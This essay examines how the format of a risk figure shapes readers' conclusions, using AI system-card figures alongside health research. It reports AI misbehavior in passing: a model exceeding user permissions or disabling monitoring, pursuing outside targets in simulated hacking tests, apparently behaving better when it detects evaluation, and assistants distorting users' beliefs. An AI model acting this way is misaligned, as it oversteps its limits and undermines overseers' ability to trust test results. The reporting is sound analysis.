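# How the format of an AI risk number shapes what policymakers and the public conclude

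## What an AI risk number says, and what counts as reading it correctly

An AI risk number is a figure for how likely, frequent or harmful an unwanted event involving an AI system is. Developers publish these figures in the documents they release with new models. Researchers derive them from logs of real conversations, and forecasters give them for events that have never happened, such as an AI catastrophe. A risk number's format is how its author expresses it, whether as a percentage, a one-in-X chance such as 1 in 250, a rate, a number of hours per incident, a count of deaths, or a word such as "unlikely".

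Readers often draw different conclusions from the same information when it is presented in different formats. The gap between their judgments is called a format effect. Most experiments on format effects concern health, weather, transport and intelligence analysis, and few concern AI. But AI developers already use different formats. OpenAI has published rates of misbehavior as percentages of tasks, while Anthropic has given the frequency of harmful conversations as 1 in so many thousand.

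### Evaluations and model cards

Many AI risk numbers come from evaluations, in which someone gives a model a set of tasks or prompts and counts how often it does a particular thing, such as refusing a dangerous request or deleting files without permission. Developers report the results in a model card or system card, which describes an AI model's tests, limits and risks. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea of the model card to Mitchell and colleagues, who wanted a standard description of a model's uses, performance, biases and limitations. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the publishers of system cards; Google mostly uses the name "model card".

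Many model cards contain no risk number. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) examined 64,116 model cards that had a risk section and found no substantive risk information in 54,448 of them, about 85%. Even with a thorough card, readers may be unable to judge whether a result is good enough for safety. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for collecting scattered evaluation results in one place, includes a score for how completely the results are documented, but notes that this score does not measure whether they are good enough. That depends on safety thresholds, which vary with the use and the jurisdiction.

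### The parts of a risk number

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the figure 0.063%. This number is almost meaningless unless the reader also knows the event, numerator, denominator, time window, test conditions, severity and source.

The event is a flag from an automated monitor for "misaligned" behavior, which in coding work mostly means going beyond what the user allowed. Some flags may be mistaken. The numerator is 34 flags and the denominator is 54,218 tasks. The figure has no time window because OpenAI counted per task; a monthly or yearly rate would require knowing how many tasks the model handles in that time. To test the model, OpenAI took old coding tasks from its own staff, had the model redo the final turn of each, and used another language model to imitate the responses of the surrounding software. The source is the model's developer, using its own monitor.

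The rate depends heavily on the severity cutoff. OpenAI grades flags from 0 to 4, and the 0.063% covers level 3 and above, which means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Flags at level 1 or 2 appeared in 13.62% of the tasks. Lowering the cutoff from level 3 to level 1 therefore multiplies the rate by more than 200, with no change in the model.

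Fracture risk calculators in medicine have the same omission. They give patients a percentage but no information about what a fracture would do to them, although roughly a fifth of people who break a hip die within a year. In *Beyond Fracture Probability*, Nguyen (2026) calls this the consequence gap.

When a risk number omits its time window or denominator, readers may supply their own. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) contrasts "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" with "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". A reader could take the first for a lifetime risk. For AI incidents, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template that makes such gaps visible: among a given subject with a given opportunity for harm,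 how many risk events occur per timeframe? The paper applies it to conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, asking in how many per calendar year AI systems encourage these or fail to discourage them. The template has no slot for test conditions because it is meant for real-world harm.

Readers of an evaluation result also need to know the test conditions. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and OpenAI included the results in the Astra card. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions more explicitly ruled the internet out, it did so in 2 of 500, or 0.4%. Both rates are correct for the same model. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line* (2026) found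 similar swings in its own tests and recommends reporting a rate of out-of-bounds behavior together with the condition that produced it. The choice of condition can also make a model look better. Fortune (2026) noted a disclaimer in OpenAI's Astra announcement that its evaluation scores were the highest at any effort setting, and observed that several different scores can be accurate, depending on how the tester ran the test.

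### Tested, observed and judged

A rate measured in tests, a rate observed in use and forecasters' estimate of a probability can all appear as "0.02%", but they can be wrong in different ways.

The failure rate on a safety test depends on how difficult the test is. OpenAI built several of Astra's safety evaluations around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. Those rates probably overstate how often ordinary users encounter the errors. A test can also understate the frequency of errors if a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's written reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the effort setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it had measured were not substantial evidence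 about the model's alignment in either direction.

Rates observed in real use don't depend on an artificial setting. *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic estimated that severe cases occur in about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 conversations, depending on the domain. "Potential" here means that the researchers counted conversations that risked such an effect, a larger and vaguer class than conversations that harmed someone.

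Few outsiders have logs like these, and the public substitutes are poor. For their question about chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues searched a database of news reports and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of harms in those twelve entries ranges from 10,014 to 110,025, because a single entry can cover many instances. Even with a precise count, readers could not tell whether the systems had become more dangerous, because wider use and more press attention also raise the count.

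Judged probabilities are not calculated from counts of events. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Numerical forecasts of AI catastrophe are also judgments, and they change with the wording of the question. Mengesha and colleagues rank expert judgment below direct measurement and below estimates pieced together from partial data. They recommend giving no estimate when the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. That rule is sensible for tracking incidents from year to year, but it would rule out much of the discussion of catastrophe, where officials may have to act on a wide range or on no estimate at all.

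### One failure rate in several formats

Suppose an AI system fails in 0.02% of sessions. A session lasts 30 minutes, people run 10 million sessions a year, and no session contains more than one failure. The table gives the same performance in five formats.

| Format | Risk number | Facts needed besides the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.02% of sessions | None |
| Rate with a fixed denominator | 2 in 10,000 sessions | None |
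| One-in-X | 1 in 5,000 sessions | None |
| Hours per incident | One failure per 2,500 hours of use | Length of a session |
| Annual total | 2,000 failures a year | Number of sessions a year |

The first three rows can be converted into one another by arithmetic alone. The last two also require usage figures. One failure per 5,000 sessions becomes one per 2,500 hours only if a session lasts half an hour on average, and the annual total is 0.0002 × 10,000,000 sessions a year.

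The same system can look safer or more dangerous when only the facts about its use change. If sessions grow to an hour, the system runs 5,000 hours per failure and looks twice as safe, though a person opening a session still faces a 0.02% chance of failure. If the number of sessions doubles, the total rises from 2,000 to 4,000 failures a year and the product looks twice as dangerous. Society does experience twice as many failures, but the risk per session is unchanged. Estimating deaths would require another fact, the share of failures that are fatal. If 1 in 1,000 of the original 2,000 failures killed one person, the expected toll would be 2 deaths a year, but the percentage doesn't support that assumption or any other about severity. Describing the risk with a word such as "rare" would require an agreed scale.

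Published figures go through the same conversion. The Decoder reported the Claude study's rates as 1 in 1,300 conversations for potential distortion of a user's sense of reality, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. It then cited ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and a total of about 76,000 conversations a day, which matches the 1-in-1,300 rate applied to roughly 100 million daily conversations. The rate comes from Claude and the usage from ChatGPT, so the total holds only if the two assistants and their users behave alike.

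This complicates experiments too. If one group reads "0.02% of sessions" and another reads "2,000 failures a year", only the second group learns how many failures happen in a year. A difference in their reactions may be a sensible response to that extra fact, so researchers shouldn't attribute it to format alone.

### What a correct reading requires

The simplest way to test readers is to take the page away and ask them to recall the number. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, a review of health research, distinguish recall from identification, which is finding the number while the page is still in view. Results can depend on how strictly recall is scored. In the experiment in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, 93% of participants exactly recalled a risk given as a whole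 number, but only 43% exactly recalled one given to three decimal places. Approximate recall, which would be enough for most policy purposes, fell only from 96% to 94%.

Remembering a number is weak evidence of understanding it. *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information* used eye-tracking and memory questions to confirm that participants had looked at their risk figures and remembered them. Many still considered the risk less severe than medical experts did, and interpreted it mainly through what they already believed about the disease.

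Ranking and computing are harder. Ranking means picking the larger or smaller of several risks, which readers have to do when they compare two model cards that use different formats. Computing means working out a figure that isn't on the page. For example, a reader who understands a failure rate of 0.02% per session should be able to work out that 50,000 sessions will produce about 10 failures. Both tests have right answers, so researchers can score them without deciding how worried people should be.

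Concern has no correct answer of this kind. It should rise with the likelihood and severity of the event, but no formula converts 0.02% into a proper level of worry. If readers of "1 in 5,000" worry more than readers of "0.02%", that result alone does not show which group is closer to a sensible view. Much depends on how people saw the risk beforehand. Nguyen reports that patients often regard a calculated fracture risk of 20% or more as low or intermediate, and a more alarming format might correct them. The same format could mislead people whose risk really is low. Critics have raised that objection to "heart age", which restates a person's cardiovascular risk as the age of their heart and tends to increase both perceived risk and distress. A more informative experiment would vary the risk as well as the format. It could then show whether a format helps readers tell risks apart, so that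 they worry more about 0.2% than about 0.02%, or only raises their worry about both by the same amount.

Trust is also a poor stand-in for accuracy. Participants in the decimal-places experiment found whole numbers the most believable, yet rounding 12.4% to 12% makes an estimate slightly less exact. In *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) conclude from the health literature that no format is best for every outcome, because stating a change in relative terms shifts people's opinions and intentions more, while absolute figures help them do arithmetic more accurately.

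The last test is whether a reader makes the same decision when only the format changes. Someone who would approve a system at 0.02% should also approve it at 1 in 5,000, because the information is identical. People often fail tests of this sort. Ancker and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence that describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses changes risky choices. Passing doesn't prove good judgment, though, because an official who approves every system would also pass.

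How well a person does on these tests depends partly on numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. Trevena and colleagues cite evidence that people, especially those with low numeracy, see a risk as larger when it is given as a frequency, such as 10 in 100, than as the equivalent percentage. Numeracy is also associated with what people decide. Nguyen describes an analysis from an international osteoporosis project that asked patients how high their fracture risk would have to be before they accepted medication. The median answer was 10% among the more numerate and 5% among the less numerate. Either answer can be reasonable, but a regulator who publishes one figure for everybody should expect it to cross some readers' threshold for action and not others'.

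All of these findings about readers come from health research. Even there, Ancker and colleagues, who drew 218 findings on reading single probabilities from 99 articles, graded most of the evidence weak or insufficient. Their article is part of a wider review that excluded topics other than health and studies of professional audiences, so applying its results to officials reading about AI means extending them to both a different subject and a different audience. In the nearest AI experiment, Bogucka and colleagues had 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public write an email for or against a proposed AI system, using either a short card or a full report. People with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. Those results concern the length and layout of a document, and don't show whether a developer should print 0.02% or 1 in 5,000.

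## Percentages, frequencies and one-in-X chances

A risk of 0.5% can also be written as 5 in 1,000 or 1 in 200. A percentage is the number of cases per hundred, so a risk below 1 in 100 needs a decimal point. "5 in 1,000" is a fixed-denominator rate, in which the writer uses the same round denominator for every risk in the document and only the numerator changes. "1 in 200" is a one-in-X chance, in which the numerator is always 1 and a larger X means a smaller risk. People often call the last two formats "frequencies", although readers respond to them differently.

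The experiments in this section concern diseases, drugs, travel, small bets and, in one case, immigration. None used AI risks, so the claims about AI that follow are inferences from those subjects.

### What the health reviews found

The largest collection of evidence comes from the Making Numbers Meaningful project. Ancker and colleagues looked for experiments comparing at least two formats for health figures, and found 316 articles on probabilities. They sorted the results by what readers had to do with the numbers. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (2025), by the same team, covers how large a single risk seems, how people feel about it and what they do in response. It draws 466 findings from 161 articles published through 2020. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) covers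 differences between risks, such as the chance of a disease with and without a drug.

Two expert reviewers scored each finding from 1 to 10 for credibility, considering the sample, the statistics and whether the comparison was fair. The team then graded groups of similar findings. Evidence is "strong" when nearly all the findings agree and at least one scored 7 or more. A single high-scoring finding counts only as weak evidence. If significant results point in opposite directions, the evidence is "insufficient", however many findings there are. Evidence can therefore be "strong" even when the effect is small.

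The table shows how the formats compare across these reviews.

| What the reader does | Format with the best support | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finds or recalls one figure | No clear winner | Findings conflict |
| Ranks several risks | Rates with the same denominator | One finding |
| Calculates with a single probability | Percentages, if any | Some findings favor percentages, others show no difference |
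| Calculates the difference between two probabilities | Fixed-denominator rates | Strong |
| Judges how large a risk is | No correct answer, but one-in-X makes risks seem larger | Strong |

The result on calculating differences between risks is the most useful for anyone comparing AI models. In four high-credibility findings, people calculated these differences more accurately from fixed-denominator rates than from percentages or one-in-X chances. A fifth, from a small study, showed no difference in accuracy between rates and percentages. One-in-X chances are harder to compare because their denominators vary. If a treatment cuts a risk from 25 in 100 to 5 in 100, a reader can subtract, but if the same cut is given as 1 in 4 to 1 in 20, the reader has to convert both figures first.

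The same problem affects Anthropic's distortion rates of 1 in 2,100 conversations for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Subtracting 2,100 from 6,000 gives a meaningless number. Written as about 4.8 and 1.7 per 10,000 conversations, the rates differ by about 3 per 10,000.

The advantage of rates over percentages is harder to explain, since subtracting 5% from 25% is the same calculation. Benda and colleagues warn that the result probably depends on the calculation people have to do, and advise writers to do the arithmetic for their readers. They also report a large study in which people answered questions about differences better from a table of percentages than from a table of rates. Percentages may be easier to look up and rates easier to calculate with, but one study is weak evidence for this.

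### The one-in-X effect

In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011) asked 63 patients on an Italian maternity ward to imagine a trip to Kenya. Some read that the risk of catching malaria was 1 in 200, and others that it was 5 in 1,000. On a seven-point scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high", the "1 in 200" group rated the probability at 3.8 on average, against 3.1 for the "5 in 1,000" group. The "1 in 200" group was also more worried, at 5.2 against 4.2, though both groups thought malaria equally severe.

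The large denominator may not be the only reason 5 in 1,000 seems small. When the researchers compared equal ratios in which neither numerator was 1, people rated 3 in 48 about the same as 10 in 160, and 2 in 5 about the same as 40 in 100. But 1 in 12 seemed larger than 10 in 120. This suggests that the 1 itself matters, although the two tests that found no difference had only 66 and 87 participants and could have missed a small one.

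The researchers also tried to remove the difference by asking people to imagine drawing a red ball from a jar of white ones, but this did not help. Showing people an icon array, a grid of small figures with the affected ones in a different color, did remove it.

There is no settled explanation for this bias. One idea is that a single case is easier to imagine. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* suggests an emotional version of this idea, that one identifiable person evokes a stronger response than a group. The study reports the same bias for immigration figures, which is the closest this research comes to a public policy question.

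Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence for the effect as strong, with 16 of 22 findings showing it. These findings are less independent than the count suggests. Thirteen of them compared one-in-X directly with ordinary rates or percentages and showed a clear effect, and 10 of those 13 come from papers led by Stefania Pighin or Miroslav Sirota. One of Sirota's papers also supplied four of the six findings that did not show the effect, which suggests that the researchers did not publish only their positive results.

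Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *"1-in-X" Bias*, tested 975 people to see whether the one-in-X format makes risk estimates more or less accurate. In four of the five experiments, participants placed a risk on a numerical scale, and their answers were compared with the true value. They overestimated one-in-X risks by an average of 6.0 percentage points and the equivalent ratios by 3.5, so the one-in-X format made their estimates less accurate. More numerate people made smaller errors overall, but the format affected them just as much.

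The effect was much weaker when people had to give a number. Responses to the two formats differed by 0.63 standard deviations on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high", but by only 0.19 on the numerical scales. An analyst who has to enter a probability in a spreadsheet may therefore be less susceptible than a minister who forms an impression from a briefing, although the experiments didn't test people doing either job.

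### Does it change decisions?

Most of this research uses imagined choices, but Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) used real money in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*. Across four online studies, they gave 1,039 British participants £1 each and a choice between a certain small loss and a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. In most of the studies the certain loss was 5 pence, so the average loss was the same for both options. Some participants read that their chance of losing the lottery was "1 in 20", and others read that it was "5 in 100".

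People who read "1 in 20" were generally less willing to gamble than those who read "5 in 100". In one sample, 29% of the "1 in 20" group chose the lottery, compared with 46% of the "5 in 100" group. When all eight samples were pooled, the odds of choosing the lottery were about 1.8 times as high with "5 in 100". Four of the samples showed a statistically significant difference, two fell just short of significance, and two showed essentially no difference.

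In one of the two samples that showed no effect, people saw a picture of all the lottery tickets and rated the probability before choosing. The picture alone did not remove the effect, because another sample saw it without giving a rating and still gambled less when the chance was "1 in 20". In the other sample with no effect, the certain loss was 7 pence, which made the lottery better by 2 pence on average, and about 70% of people took it in both formats. The format had still mattered when the certain loss was 6 pence. This suggests that the format matters most when a decision is close, and that a clear advantage on one side can outweigh it. If that holds for AI, the one-in-X format would have little influence on a regulator with an easy case and more on one who is nearly undecided. However, the evidence for a cutoff comes from a single sample of 129 people betting a pound.

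*Getting Lost in the "Realm of Possibility"* (LaCour, Serra and colleagues, 2023) compared several numerical formats and verbal phrases by giving 3,207 people a choice between two options. One-in-X did not always make risks seem larger than percentages did. With one-in-X, people also saw less risk as the true probability rose. X gets smaller as a risk grows, so some participants may have taken a bigger X to mean a bigger danger. If so, one-in-X can lead readers to rank risks backwards, which is a worse problem than exaggeration.

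The effect may also depend on the size of the risk. Most of the ratios in these experiments lie between 1 in 200 and 1 in 3, while a failure rate for an AI model might be 1 in 5,000. In the experiment closest to that rate, which Pighin and colleagues cite from the COVID-19 pandemic, people were less inclined to vacation in a country where "1 in 3,811" people currently tested positive than in one where "26 out of 100,000" did. This gives some reason to expect the effect at the rates AI developers publish, but it is only one experiment, and it measured intentions.

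Sirota and colleagues cite research in which about 80% of family physicians preferred the one-in-X format for telling patients about prenatal risks. An AI developer who uses it may simply have the same habit. Still, a developer who writes "1 in 5,000" will probably alarm readers somewhat more than one who writes the same risk as "2 in 10,000", so anyone comparing the two should first convert both figures to the same format.

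### Ratio bias, or why the bigger numbers sometimes win

An older line of research seems to show the opposite. Experimenters offer people a prize for drawing a red jelly bean from either of two trays, one with 3 red beans out of 10 and the other with 30 out of 100. The chances are identical, yet people tend to choose the larger tray. Psychologists call this ratio bias. Kirkpatrick and Epstein introduced the experiment in 1992, and Denes-Raj and Epstein continued the work in a 1994 paper subtitled "When people behave against their better judgment". A common explanation is denominator neglect, where people give too much weight to the number of red beans and too little to the total.

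With jelly beans, people tend to see 30 in 100 as a larger chance than 3 in 10, but with malaria they tend to see 1 in 200 as larger than 5 in 1,000. Sirota and colleagues point to a difference in procedure. Experiments on ratio bias usually ask people to compare two ratios, whereas experiments on the one-in-X effect show each person one ratio and ask how large it is. Nobody has yet worked out exactly when each bias prevails.

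The one-in-X effect is the more likely problem when a news story gives a single AI failure rate. In a table of evaluation results, readers may compare the numerators and neglect the denominators. In OpenAI's Astra card, for example, a reader scanning for big numbers would notice the 34 flags in 54,218 coding tasks before the 2 attempts on outside targets in 500 hacking runs. The two tests count different behavior, but the rate in the hacking runs is about six times as high.

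That mistake was common in an experiment described in *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health*. Participants saw that 5 of 100 treated patients had died, compared with 80 of 800 untreated ones. The treatment halved the death rate, from 10% to 5%, but comparing 5 deaths with 80 makes it look far more effective. The benefit was overestimated by 71% of participants with low numeracy and 25% of those with high numeracy. Giving both groups the same denominator, as 5 and 10 deaths per 100, prevents this error.

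The format can also affect how large a change in risk seems. Pighin and colleagues describe an experiment by Suk and colleagues in which people chose between two charity campaigns. One promised to cut deaths from "1 in 181 to 1 in 667" and the other from "55 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000". These are the same improvement, but more people chose the one-in-X campaign, and it received larger donations on average. In that format, the denominator rises by nearly 500. A developer could similarly make the progress between two versions of a model seem larger by reporting it as one-in-X chances.

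### Percentages below 1%

Percentages avoid the one-in-X effect, but they are awkward for small risks. Trevena and colleagues report that about three quarters of US adults cannot convert 1 in 1,000 into a percentage (0.1%). Likely errors include misplacing the decimal point by one place, which changes the risk tenfold, and dropping the percent sign, which changes it a hundredfold, since 0.02% is a probability of 0.0002, not 0.02. Many of the rates AI developers publish are in this range.

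Some people misunderstand one-in-X chances too. Trevena and colleagues also report that about a quarter of adults cannot pick the largest of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. *How do people interpret information about colorectal cancer screening* describes a man with higher educational qualifications who thought aloud as he read a booklet and took a lifetime risk of 1 in 20 to mean "one in four of the population".

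Even converting a larger percentage into a rate can be hard. *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients* asked cancer patients which statements were true of a treatment with a 5% risk of serious complications. Only 36% chose "50 out of 1000 people will experience this complication", while 76% chose the statement that the risk was low but they were still at risk. Both answers were correct, and some patients may have stopped after finding one, so the 36% probably understates how many could do the conversion. Still, the result suggests that people understand the general message of a percentage more readily than the number of people it represents.

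The best evidence on very small risks comes from pandemic surveys of 5,520 people in the UK, reported by Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*. The surveys tested risks of death ranging from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10,000. The same risk seemed lower as a percentage than as a number in 100, a number in 1,000 or a one-in-X chance. The researchers recommend giving mainly the percentage and adding a count out of 10,000 for balance, because the count makes the risk seem larger.

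This conflicts with the Making Numbers Meaningful reviews, in which Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that percentages and fixed-denominator rates make a risk seem equally large. Those reviews drew on studies published before Freeman's surveys. Freeman and colleagues describe the effects in their surveys as generally small, so smaller experiments could easily have missed them, which may explain the disagreement. Percentages and rates are probably close enough in effect that a writer can choose whichever is clearer without worrying much about which is more alarming.

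However, standard advice on presenting health risks doesn't quite fit AI. *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* (Waters, Foust and colleagues, 2021) lists percentages and numbers in 100 as recommended formats for cancer risks, and advises against one-in-X. Those formats work for a 12% chance of cancer, but a failure rate of 0.02% would become 0.02 in 100, which is no improvement. Following Freeman and colleagues, a developer could write "0.02%, or 2 in 10,000 sessions" and use the same denominator of 10,000 for every other rate in the document.

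### Natural frequencies and false alarms

Answering some questions requires combining several probabilities. Suppose a company runs a detector that looks for misuse in conversations with an AI model. The detector catches 95% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of innocent conversations. Misuse occurs in 0.01% of conversations. How likely is a flagged conversation to be misuse?

Many people would guess about 95%. Counting cases in one imagined set of conversations gives the right answer:

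1. Of 1,000,000 conversations, 100 are misuse and 999,900 are innocent.
2. The detector flags 95 of the 100 that are misuse.
3. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent ones, which is 9,999.
4. That makes 10,094 flags, of which 95 are real.

The answer is 95 divided by 10,094, or about 0.9%. Counts like these are natural frequencies, which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage proposed in a 1995 paper, *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*. Bayesian reasoning here means working out how much evidence, such as a flag, should change a probability.

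Natural frequencies help because the counts already reflect how rare misuse is. The 95 real flags and the 9,999 false ones come from the same million conversations, so a reader can add and compare them directly. A fixed denominator is harmful in this case. "The detector flags 950 in 1,000 cases of misuse and 10 in 1,000 innocent conversations" is accurate, but it leaves out that innocent conversations outnumber misuse by almost 10,000 to 1.

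That ratio largely determines what a flag is worth. The table keeps the detector the same and changes only how common misuse is.

| Misuse per million conversations | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

The last row resembles a test set in which half of the examples are misuse. A developer could truthfully report that 99% of flags were correct in testing, then deploy the detector on ordinary traffic and find that more than 99% of its flags there are wrong. A company that automatically blocked every flagged conversation would block about 105 innocent ones for each case of misuse. The detector could still be useful as a first filter, because people would review only 10,094 conversations instead of a million.

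Natural frequencies make such problems easier. Even so, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, cite a meta-analysis in which 76% of participants given natural frequencies, including medical professionals, failed to work out what a positive test meant. The paper's own trial compared natural frequencies with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the share of real cases that test positive divided by the share of non-cases that test positive. For the misuse detector, it is 95% divided by 1%, or 95.

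To use the likelihood ratio, the reader starts with the odds, the number of real cases against the number of others, and multiplies by the ratio. Before a flag, the odds of misuse are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by the ratio of 95 gives odds of 95 to 9,999 after a flag, the same result as before. The method is convenient because a second test needs only one more multiplication. If a second detector is just as accurate and also flags the conversation, the odds become 9,025 to 9,999, or about a 47% chance of misuse, assuming the two detectors make their mistakes independently. Two language models that read the same conversation could easily flag it because of the same innocent sentence, and then the second flag would add much less evidence.

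Schulz and colleagues gave 329 medical and psychology students problems about an imaginary virus, using both natural frequencies and likelihood ratios in random order. With one positive test, 36.2% got the right answer from natural frequencies and 21.6% from likelihood ratios. With two positive tests, 4.9% got it from natural frequencies and 10.6% from likelihood ratios. The advantage of natural frequencies with one test was clear among the medical students but not among the psychology students. The most common mistake with natural frequencies was to answer with the share of infected people who test positive, which is like answering 95% to the question about the misuse detector.

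The trial had no group that saw ordinary percentages, so it shows only which of two specialized formats works better. Its results are also a reason to be careful with likelihood ratios in public documents. Students found them harder to understand, yet rated the same test as more accurate when it was described with them. A company could truthfully advertise that a flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 95, and readers might trust the detector too much.

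Natural frequencies are the better choice for one detector. For two detectors in a row, likelihood ratios have a small advantage, but about nine in ten students still get the answer wrong. Because errors are so common, developers should do the calculation for the reader. The system card can give the counts and then state the result: "Of every 1,000 conversations the detector flags, about 9 are misuse."

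## Relative and absolute changes, success rates and failure rates

Many AI risk numbers describe a change, such as a new model failing half as often as the previous one. The absolute change is the new risk minus the baseline (the old risk), and the relative change is that difference divided by the baseline. If a failure rate falls from 2% to 1%, it has fallen by 1 percentage point in absolute terms and by 50% in relative terms.

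The gap between two percentages is measured in percentage points, and leaving out the word "points" can badly mislead readers. A 50% increase on a risk of 10% brings it to 15%, but a reader who takes it to mean 50 points will think the risk is now 60%. Multiples such as "twice the risk" or a "40-fold" improvement in safeguards are relative changes too. Twice the risk is a 100% increase, and three times is a 200% increase.

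Readers can't tell how much a relative change matters unless they know the baseline. A developer could describe every row of this table as "failures cut by half".

| Failure rate | Absolute change | Failures avoided per 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 10 points | 1,000 |
| 2% to 1% | 1 point | 100 |
| 0.02% to 0.01% | 0.01 points | 1 |

The experiments on relative and absolute changes described below all concern health. A few experiments on success and failure rates used AI systems.

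### The BBC experiment

The most realistic test used a live news story, a March 2019 article on the BBC News website about a study that linked eating mushrooms to a lower risk of mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory and thinking. The BBC and a team of researchers prepared two versions. In one, people who ate more than two portions a week had a 50% lower chance of the condition than people who ate less than one. The other gave the two groups' chances as roughly 9 in 100 and 19 in 100. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, analyzed answers from 1,093 readers who followed a link at the end of the article.

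The table compares the 189 people who read only "50%" and had to estimate the two rates from it with the 313 who read the rates in the other version and only had to recall them.

| Group in the story | True rate per 100 | Median estimate from "50%" | Median error from "50%" | Median error when recalling the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate few mushrooms | 19 | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| Ate many mushrooms | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

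The median estimates were close to correct, probably because high and low guesses canceled out. But 97% of these readers gave wrong estimates, and a typical reader's estimate of a 19-in-100 risk was off by 11 percentage points.

Most of the 189 respondents understood what "50%" meant. Thirty gave the higher risk to people who ate many mushrooms, but among the rest, the most common answer made one rate half of the other. Respondents had to guess the baseline, so someone who answered 40 and 20 had understood the percentage but still got both rates wrong.

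Readers who saw the rates had trouble converting them into a relative change. The correct answer was 53%, but the most common response was 10, the change in percentage points. The question was ambiguous, so answering 10 was not clearly a mistake, but it suggests that people easily mix up the two measures.

Readers rated the story with absolute figures about as interesting and easy to understand as the version that said "50%", though journalists may worry that absolute figures make a story dull or hard to follow. People who had read "50%" rated the story harder to understand if they first had to estimate the rates. Farmer and colleagues think the task made these readers question how well they had understood the story.

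The participants were volunteers, averaging 52 years old, and about 80% had a degree. Random assignment was also incomplete, because the BBC showed the version with rates by default and some browsers could not load the other one. More basically, one group remembered numbers that the other group had to guess. The experiment therefore measures how much readers lose without the baseline, but not which format they read better when both contain the same information.

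The accurate medians may not carry over to AI. Many BBC readers probably had some idea how common mental decline is, but few people know even roughly how often a chatbot fails. Farmer and colleagues also warn that a crowd might do worse with a risk of 1 in 10,000.

### Patients, doctors and dentists

Relative figures also affect choices. In an older experiment that Farmer and colleagues cite, 470 clinic patients chose between two equally effective medicines for an imaginary disease. Of these patients, 57% chose the medicine whose benefit was given in relative terms, and 15% chose the one whose benefit was given in absolute terms. Their answers to further questions suggested that they had ignored their chance of getting the disease and assumed they would get it. If they were certain to get it, a 50% relative reduction would also be a reduction of 50 percentage points.

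Relative figures can sway doctors too. In a survey in Geneva, 1,431 doctors and 1,121 patients read about a new drug that cut the death rate from 6% to 4% but had more side effects. Among doctors who read that it reduced mortality by a third, 94% rated it more effective than the old drug, compared with 68% of those who read the two death rates. The figures for patients were similar, at about 90% and 67%.

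Respondents may have weighed the side effects differently, so there is no correct percentage who should favor the new drug. But when another group of doctors saw the relative reduction, the death rates and the survival rates together, 70% favored it. That is close to the result for death rates alone, which suggests that the relative reduction by itself made the drug seem better than it would to a doctor who saw all three.

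Relative wording can also exaggerate harms. Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills (2004), in *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, asked 952 adults in Michigan whether they would recommend that a female friend take a drug to prevent a bone disease. About 67% said yes at first. Fewer did after hearing that the drug increased the risk of breast cancer, and the drop was larger when the increase was given in relative terms. Trevena and colleagues note that relative reductions seem larger than absolute ones, particularly when the baseline risk is small. Many AI failure rates are small in this way.

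Absolute figures don't guarantee understanding, though. *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding* (Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues, 2024) gave 101 Brazilian dentists an invented scenario about gum disease. In it, 4 in 100 patients would lose several teeth without treatment, 3 with treatment, and 2 with treatment plus antibiotics. Half the dentists read these counts, while the others read that the baseline was 4% and that treatment reduced it by 25%, or by 50% with antibiotics.

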